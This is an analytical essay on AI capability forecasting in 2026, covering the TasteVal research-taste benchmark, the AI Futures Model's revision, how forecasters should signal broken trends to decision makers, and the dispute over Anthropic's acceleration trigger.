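In October 2026, the benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured one of the inputs, experimental research taste, which is the ability to design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models from 2023 to 2026 eight machine-learning problems. To separate taste from programming skill, they had each model only describe its experiments in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried them all out on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Each run could use up to 40 hours on the chip.

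Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the expert baseline and compared each AI run with it in two ways.

The compute multiplier measures efficiency. It compares the two runs at the final score of whichever did worse:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{hours the expert needed to reach that score}}{\text{hours the AI model needed to reach it}}$$

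If the AI model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours and the expert took 40, the compute multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier ignores time and compares only the final results:

$$\text{performance multiplier}=\frac{\text{AI model's score}-\text{naive score}}{\text{expert's score}-\text{naive score}}$$

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged both multipliers over runs and problems, then ran a Chow test at every possible date to look for a break.

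| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Break | 11 December 2025 (*p* < 0.001) | None significant (*p* = 0.12) |
| Doubling time before | 14.0 months (6.6 to 54) | 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) |
| Doubling time after | 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) | Same trend throughout |

The ranges are 95% intervals. For the compute multiplier, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the break date again in every resample, so those intervals include uncertainty about the date. Those intervals don't overlap, which is strong evidence that this measure sped up. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, while GPT-4's was 0.03.

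The same runs can give both answers because an expert's later progress takes much longer than their early progress. The next table shows this for an imaginary problem. Four AI models, released 7.3 months apart, each use all 40 hours, and their performance doubles every 14.6 months.

| AI model's final score, relative to the expert's | Hours the expert needed for that score | Compute multiplier | Doubling time since the previous model |
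|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3 | 0.075 | – |
| 50% | 5 | 0.125 | 10 months |
| 71% | 12 | 0.3 | 6 months |
| 100% | 40 | 1 | 4 months |

Performance grows at a constant rate, but the doubling time of the compute multiplier falls from 10 months to 4. The last few points of score take the expert most of the 40 hours, so an AI model that gains them suddenly looks much more efficient. A gradual change like this could also make two straight lines fit much better than one, even though nothing happened on a particular date.

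Above the expert's level, the compute multiplier depends only on how soon an AI model reaches the expert's final score. A model that gets there in 10 hours instead of 20 has twice the compute multiplier even if it ends with the same result. (To measure progress beyond this point, Jaffe and Sherburn compared some recent models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result.)

In the real data, the compute and performance multipliers doubled at about the same rate before December 2025. Since then, the compute multiplier has doubled almost five times for each doubling of the performance multiplier, so each doubling of efficiency has come with a final result about 15% better. The test may also have missed a real break in the performance trend, since a *p*-value of 0.12 is only weak evidence that nothing changed and the interval for the performance doubling time is wide.

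Growth models of AI research need the compute multiplier, because doubling it has the same effect as running each experiment on a chip twice as fast. The performance multiplier is better for predicting how good AI's best solution will be after a fixed amount of computing, and it gives no reason to expect a sudden change. The three-month doubling time depends on the budget, the coding agent and the skill of the experts, so it may not apply to research inside AI companies.

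The break remained when Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against ECI scores instead of dates. Each doubling of the multiplier used to take 15.7 ECI points and now takes 4.6. Research taste began to improve more for each point of general capability, so faster general progress can't be the whole explanation.

The benchmark is limited to problems that are easy to score and need only one chip, and it doesn't require AI models to choose which problems are worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the compute multipliers of two AI models each fell by about half. The similar drops gave no sign that the trend would be slower on less clearly defined work, but a test with only two models and four problems could easily have missed a difference.

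None of the 540 official AI solutions that were classified contained a wholly new idea. Neither did the human ones, so this doesn't show that AI was less original than the experts on these problems. It does mean the trend reflects progress in tuning and combining known methods, so the trend could slow if further gains require new ones.

### How the AI Futures Model failed

The AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), simulates how AI takes over AI research and how much that speeds up progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each make forecasts with their own parameter values. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues acknowledged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's finding was a surprise. They inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly the result if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three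 months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

If METR's estimate is right, the forecast has broken down. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and at the low end the same calculation gives an AI-driven acceleration of only about 1.2. The "under 4%" figure was calculated as if METR's estimate were exact, so the evidence against the model is weaker than that figure suggests.

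The forecast dates had already been moving earlier. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. In August it moved to November 2027. If forecasters use all the available information, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction, counting November's, would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so they were a warning sign, but not proof, that the forecasts weren't using all the available information.

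In August, three methods of predicting when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues took this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. However, the methods differed only in how they estimated the capability needed for full coding automation. They shared the rest of the model, including its assumptions about how much AI speeds up research before that point, so comparing their dates couldn't reveal an error in the shared parts.

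### Filtering the simulated futures

To update the model quickly, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues filtered its results without changing its equations or parameter ranges. The model simulates many possible futures, drawing a new value for each uncertain parameter each time. The team kept only the futures in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress in November 2026 matched the estimate of 1.7, and took the new dates from those.

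They focused on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which they define roughly as AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers and do better than the best human team working without AI. The table compares the filtered model with their simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Predicted arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to 1.7× in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Same, also filtered to 1.2× in May | Later |
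| Recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

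The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use data from Anthropic about the same few months, and the forecasters name METR's assessment as the biggest single influence on their new dates. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, most of the methods would be wrong in the same direction.

### What went wrong in the model?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and missing mechanisms, but their preliminary analysis reached no strong conclusion. Earlier decisions suggest some possible explanations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before full automation. METR's finding contradicts that assumption more directly than any other. In August, Kokotajlo also put the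 uplift from AI in coding at 2, although Anthropic's employees had reported 4. It was reasonable to discount their answers for bias, but the discount may have been too large.

TasteVal suggests another candidate. Under Kokotajlo's parameters, research taste doubled about every 8 ECI points, but in the benchmark it doubled every 4.6. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the 4.6 figure into the model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste grows as fast in real AI research as on their eight problems. Still, this direct measurement of one input gave a reason to revise the model before METR's assessment appeared.

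Filtering can't show which of these explanations is correct, because it only keeps the simulated futures that match the observed data, and all of them follow the model's existing equations. If extra experimental compute caused part of the acceleration but the model includes automation as the only cause, filtering will select futures with too much automation and lead to a forecast that AI research will soon be fully automated.

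If fewer than 4% of 10,000 simulations reach 1.7, the new dates depend on fewer than 400 selected futures. These come from the extreme end of the parameter ranges, where forecasters usually have the least reason to trust their guesses.

### The danger of refitting to one estimate

A forecaster who filters to exactly 1.7 also ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose the old model gave a median acceleration of 1.25 with a 4% chance of more than 1.7, and the new estimate is 1.7 with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 2.4. On a log scale, the model and the estimate are about equally precise, so the best combined value is halfway between them, at about 1.5. A forecaster who thinks the model is broken should give it less than equal weight, but needs a reason for thinking so beyond the one surprising estimate.

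Small errors matter even more when the forecaster uses two estimates to calculate a growth rate. If AI's contribution rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. If the true figure for May was 1.4, that part doubled only about every 7.4 months. Nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, but they lead to very different forecast dates for full automation.

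Other commentators also think the revised dates are too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers SAR in 2027 a serious possibility but less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat it as the default. Tadepalli objects to the step after SAR, arguing that METR's evidence concerns automating AI research, whereas AI that outperforms experts in every field might need data from outside AI research, which could take much longer to collect.

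I think the forecasters were right to shorten their timelines but should have given the filtered model little weight until it had predicted something new. Half of the selected futures reach SAR after the median date of February 2027, so if SAR hasn't arrived by March, that will be only weak evidence against the model. Measuring the acceleration again would be a much more informative test, and the forecasters can do it soon, because any path that reaches SAR within a few months must already be climbing well above 1.7. To make the test fair, they should record the filtered model's prediction before they see the new measurement, and compare it with the unfiltered August model's prediction.

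## How to tell decision makers that a forecast no longer holds

A break in a trend matters to a decision maker only if it changes what they should do. A company that plans its security spending around an AI forecast needs to know how likely it is that the forecast has failed, what to expect instead, and when better evidence will arrive. Most of the tests in the earlier sections give only a yes-or-no answer or a *p*-value.

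### When is a possible break worth acting on?

Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that will occur only if the trend has broken. Taking the precaution costs *C* either way. Waiting costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. If the precaution prevents only part of the loss, *L* is the part it prevents.

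Let the precaution cost 5 and the loss be 100, so the decision maker should act when the probability of a break is above 5%. Before running a test, the forecaster puts that probability at 10%. The test detects a real break 80% of the time and has a false alarm rate of 10%. After an alarm, the probability of a break is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.1}=47\%$$

If the test raises no alarm, the probability that the forecast no longer holds is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.81), or 2.4%. The decision maker should act if there is an alarm and otherwise wait.

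The initial 10% was already above the threshold, so without a test the right choice would have been to act. Following the test costs 2.85 on average, compared with 5 for always acting and 10 for never acting. The test saves money because it shows when the precaution is unnecessary.

The initial probability is usually the least certain number in the calculation, but it doesn't have to be precise. In this example, acting only when the test raises an alarm is the best policy for any initial probability between about 0.7% and 19%. Below that range, waiting is better even after an alarm, and above it, acting is better even without one.

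The threshold also differs between decision makers. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions. A forecaster who announces only "break" or "no break" has chosen one threshold for everyone, so reporting the probability of a break is better.

### Why the usual 5% level answers a different question

The 5% level fixes how often a test gives a false alarm when nothing has changed, whereas the decision maker needs the probability of a break given the data. The significance level also ignores how likely a break was beforehand and what each kind of mistake costs. (The threshold in the example is also 5%, but only by coincidence.)

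The next table shows what happens when the forecaster makes the same test stricter or more lenient, assuming that its statistic is normally distributed.

| False alarm rate | Real breaks detected | Probability of a break after an alarm | After silence | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 82% | 6.1% | 6.06 |
| 5% | 68% | 60% | 3.6% | 3.73 |
| 10% | 80% | 47% | 2.4% | 2.85 |
| 24% | 92% | 30% | 1.1% | 2.32 |
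| 40% | 97% | 21% | 0.6% | 2.59 |

The test with the lowest expected loss has a false alarm rate of 24%, which few journals would accept. If a test at the 1% level raises no alarm, the probability of a break is still 6.1%, which is above the threshold for acting. A decision maker who waits in that case therefore loses more on average than one who always acts. If the loss from taking the precaution were 50 instead of 5, a strict test would be the right one.

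### Fan charts and scenarios at the Bank of England

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts since 1996. The fan is darkest around the most likely path, widens over time, and is meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. The Bank sets the width from its past forecast errors and its policymakers' judgement, so the fan mostly describes uncertainty under past conditions. In early 2021, its central forecast put inflation close to 2% in late 2022. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the top of the fan.

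Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it drop its fan charts. He thought their conceptual basis was weak and the public paid little attention to them. He wanted the Bank to publish scenarios, which are forecasts under different assumptions, such as a jump in energy prices. A scenario can show what the Bank would do if an assumption failed. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios alongside its central forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

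Sarma and colleagues similarly want governments to plan for short AI timelines without first agreeing on how likely they are, as governments do for a crisis over Taiwan. But scenarios often come without probabilities, and then nobody can apply the cost-loss rule to them or check afterwards how good they were. A planner who must choose between precautions needs rough probabilities as well as scenarios.

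Bernanke also recommended that staff routinely report large forecast errors and their sources, especially errors that wrong assumptions about inputs such as energy prices can't explain. AI forecasters can check for such errors by rerunning an old forecast with the computing power that developers actually used. If the error disappears, the forecaster was wrong about computing power, and the fitted relationship may still hold.

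### The climate panel's two scales

A probability of 10% can rest on decades of data or on a guess. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change therefore uses two scales. Its confidence scale, from very low to very high, rates the quality of the evidence and the agreement between studies. Its likelihood scale assigns fixed probability ranges to words such as "likely".

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
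| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In 2019 the panel judged, with medium confidence, that the Atlantic circulation was "very unlikely" to collapse this century. Readers could tell that the panel put the risk below 10% and that new evidence might well change its mind.

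David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's words on people in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so "very unlikely" risks seemed more probable. Readers' interpretations were more accurate when the numbers appeared next to the words. A forecaster who has a number should give it, because even a decision maker who correctly reads "very unlikely" as 0–10% can't tell whether the risk is above the 5% threshold in the worked example.

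For AI, the two scales would help separate the evidence for a speed-up from the evidence about its cause. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic is a subjective guess based on data that outsiders mostly can't see, so it should get a lower confidence grade than the finding that progress sped up.

### Tornado warnings and alarm fatigue

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado watch when conditions over a large area favour tornadoes, and a warning when radar or a spotter indicates one. In 2012 it began grading warnings by the damage it expects, up to "catastrophic". Historically, about three in four warnings have been false alarms. That share can be high even when the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-events that trigger an alarm, is low.

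Accepting a poor record like this can be sensible, because sheltering takes a few minutes and may save a life. The easiest test to run in the worked example has almost the same record, with 70% of its alarms false.

People may stop listening to warnings after too many false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes kill more people in areas with more false alarms. Where the share of warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm record didn't predict whether residents took shelter.

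In the worked example, a little alarm fatigue is enough to change which test is best. If the 24% test's extra false alarms led the decision maker to ignore just 7% of alarms, the 10% test would be as good. With a new AI model every two months, the 24% test would give a false alarm about every eight months while the trend held, which could plausibly cause some fatigue among busy officials.

Graded warnings reduce this problem if each grade calls for a different response. At a 5% probability of a break, a company might start collecting more data and extending its logs, and at 50% it might delay a launch. If the 5% warning turns out to be a false alarm, the company has wasted little.

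### How METR and Cotra corrected themselves

AI forecasters have no standard way to announce that a forecast no longer holds, but some have done so openly. In a notice on 8 May 2026, METR was unusually clear about the limits of its measure, calling its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR also dates its corrections and lists recent AI models that it hasn't measured. The list matters because readers can mistake a missing model for a pause in progress.

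The notice doesn't tell readers which way the errors run, what to use instead or when longer tasks will be ready. Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's harder tasks on 20 November, more than six months later. If horizons doubled every four months, they tripled in that time. (The title of the November update does warn that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so even a reader who goes no further learns of the problem.)

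Cotra publicly scored the January forecast ten months before it was due. Its median was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra had chosen a higher median because growth might have sped up. On 5 March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

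If Cotra's January forecast was lognormal, as is common for quantities that grow by multiplication, it implied only about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra's central guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

Cotra published the old forecast, the new evidence and its weaknesses, and a replacement forecast, which is more than most forecasters do. But the new forecast had no range, and Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to test it. In November, Faisal reported a working week (about 40 hours) for GPT-6 Astra, which is 0.7 doublings above the January median and 1.3 doublings below the new forecast of 100 hours. The correction may prove too large, but this result doesn't settle which forecast was better, because METR used new tasks and the year isn't over.

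### Anthropic's trigger for dramatic acceleration

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to revise a forecast or act. One of the most important in AI is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research that Anthropic can meet in two ways. The first is an AI model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that

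- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that much of this doubling comes from automated research or engineering rather than from causes such as more staff or computing power, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

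Doubling the rate of progress means making what used to be two years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods each used to give a threefold gain per year, together they multiplied effective computing power by 9 each year. At double that rate, effective computing power would grow 81-fold in a year.

This definition is clearer than the one in version 3, which Anthropic acknowledged could be read as referring either to the rate of progress or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic reworded it in version 3.1. The two readings differ greatly in Cotra's simple model from the previous section, where doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 20%, and doubling the rate of overall progress takes a ninefold increase in productivity.

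If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and use AI to check them for threats, regularly test its models' alignment, and produce reports with outside review. It isn't obliged to pause, and although it recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, it says it can't commit to following them on its own.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic had met it

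In August, Anthropic reported that the threshold had not been met. It added that it was less confident of this than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Some of the next steps came through its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
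|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | It is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | It appears to have been crossed already |
| 9 November | Report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met it, judging by what it expects from future models |

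These positions conflict less than they seem to. The report on Mythos 5.2 is about one model, while the prospectus is about the pace of progress across models. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July, which is compatible with METR calling a crossing plausible.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the wording of the trigger, which doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be. Brinsa reports that METR's main estimate was 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that is a 95% interval, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is roughly 40%. That is more than enough for someone who wants to act on a 5% risk, but too low for someone who wants the doubling to be more likely than not. The phrase "may imminently meet" doesn't settle the disagreement, because it could describe a chance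 of 20% or 90%.

The baseline is also debatable because METR's comparison period included a slow stretch for Anthropic, which could make the later speed-up look larger. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace had been 20% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. The second condition is much easier to meet because AI's role only has to be plausible, and METR's guess of 80% is clearly high enough.

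Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagrees with Anthropic's decision not to count Mythos 5.2 as meeting the threshold. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's assessments in general as a matter of "vibes", in which the company gathers data and then decides whether a somewhat better model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz still considers most of the resulting decisions good.

The word "expect" makes the policy vague, but it is also a strength because it allows action before benchmark results arrive. Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that it might not notice a major acceleration until after it had happened, and admitted in the November version that this had occurred before. Waiting for benchmark results would repeat the problem. Almost four months passed between 15 July and the determination of 10 November, and at twice the old pace that is nearly eight months of progress.

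Outsiders can't check an expectation if they can't see the forecast behind it. Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't state which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw forecasts for one future model but couldn't publish them. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster.

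That is a fair reason to withhold technical details, but not everything. A company could publish a probability that progress will double by a given date and let an outside evaluator confirm that it matches the internal forecast. Readers could then score the company's judgement without learning how it trains its models.

### Can companies game a trigger?

A company that must spend money once a threshold is crossed has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as below the threshold, even if it never lies. Anthropic accurately stated in public that the acceleration was below two, but one private indicator was at 1.97, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company about to sell shares may also gain from appearing to progress quickly, so the bias could go in either direction.

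A clear numerical trigger can fail even if nobody games it. In August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it wouldn't consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment had nearly fallen to 7% within six months, but it had stopped being a good guide to the economy's spare capacity, and the economy still didn't seem to need higher rates. The Bank replaced the guidance in February 2014 and didn't raise rates until November 2017.

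The triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest for AI have similar weaknesses. They propose revising long timelines when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first is close to something METR can measure, but a developer could train for it. The second needs a definition of "half of AI research", because half of research tasks could be much less than half of the work that matters.

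Vague triggers are no safer, since a company can interpret them to suit itself. A better defence is to use several measures that are hard to improve at the same time, such as private test tasks, the growth of experimental computing power and the share of research that runs without human help. An outside evaluator should fix the baseline and the method of analysis before the results arrive. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. Its trigger would then be more like a graded alert, and less would depend on whether the figure is 1.97 or 2.

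### What a breakdown notice should contain

Decision makers can use a short notice if it gives the failed assumption, the evidence, other possible explanations, a replacement for the forecast and the date of the next test. The table shows such a notice for time horizons in early March 2026, written for someone who had relied on a doubling time of seven months. The probabilities are only illustrative.

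| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed assumption | Time horizons will keep doubling about every seven months. |
| Evidence | Continuing the old rate from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives 3.5 hours for February. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. |
| Explanations | Lasting speed-up (50%), one-time jump (25%), measurement error or an unusually good model (25%). |
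| Replacement | About 68 hours by December if horizons now double every four months, or 32 hours if they jumped once. Plans should allow for both. |
| Next test | When METR has measured three more models on tasks longer than 30 hours, and no later than 1 December. |

Each explanation needs a probability because each calls for a different response. If horizons jumped once, a developer has to bring its safeguards forward by a fixed number of months. If growth is faster, the time available keeps shrinking relative to the old plan. If the measurement is wrong, the developer may only need to pay for a better one.

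The forecaster also has to choose a test that can tell the explanations apart. By June, a doubling time of four months would give a horizon of 24 hours, and a single jump would give 18. The gap is less than half a doubling, and METR's tasks were no longer reliable at either length, so a test in June would have settled very little. By December the gap is just over one doubling, so testing several models on longer tasks could give useful evidence.

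A fixed date also stops the forecaster from waiting for a convenient result. If the longer tasks aren't ready by 1 December, the forecaster should report that the question is still open and withdraw any replacement forecast that depended on the answer.
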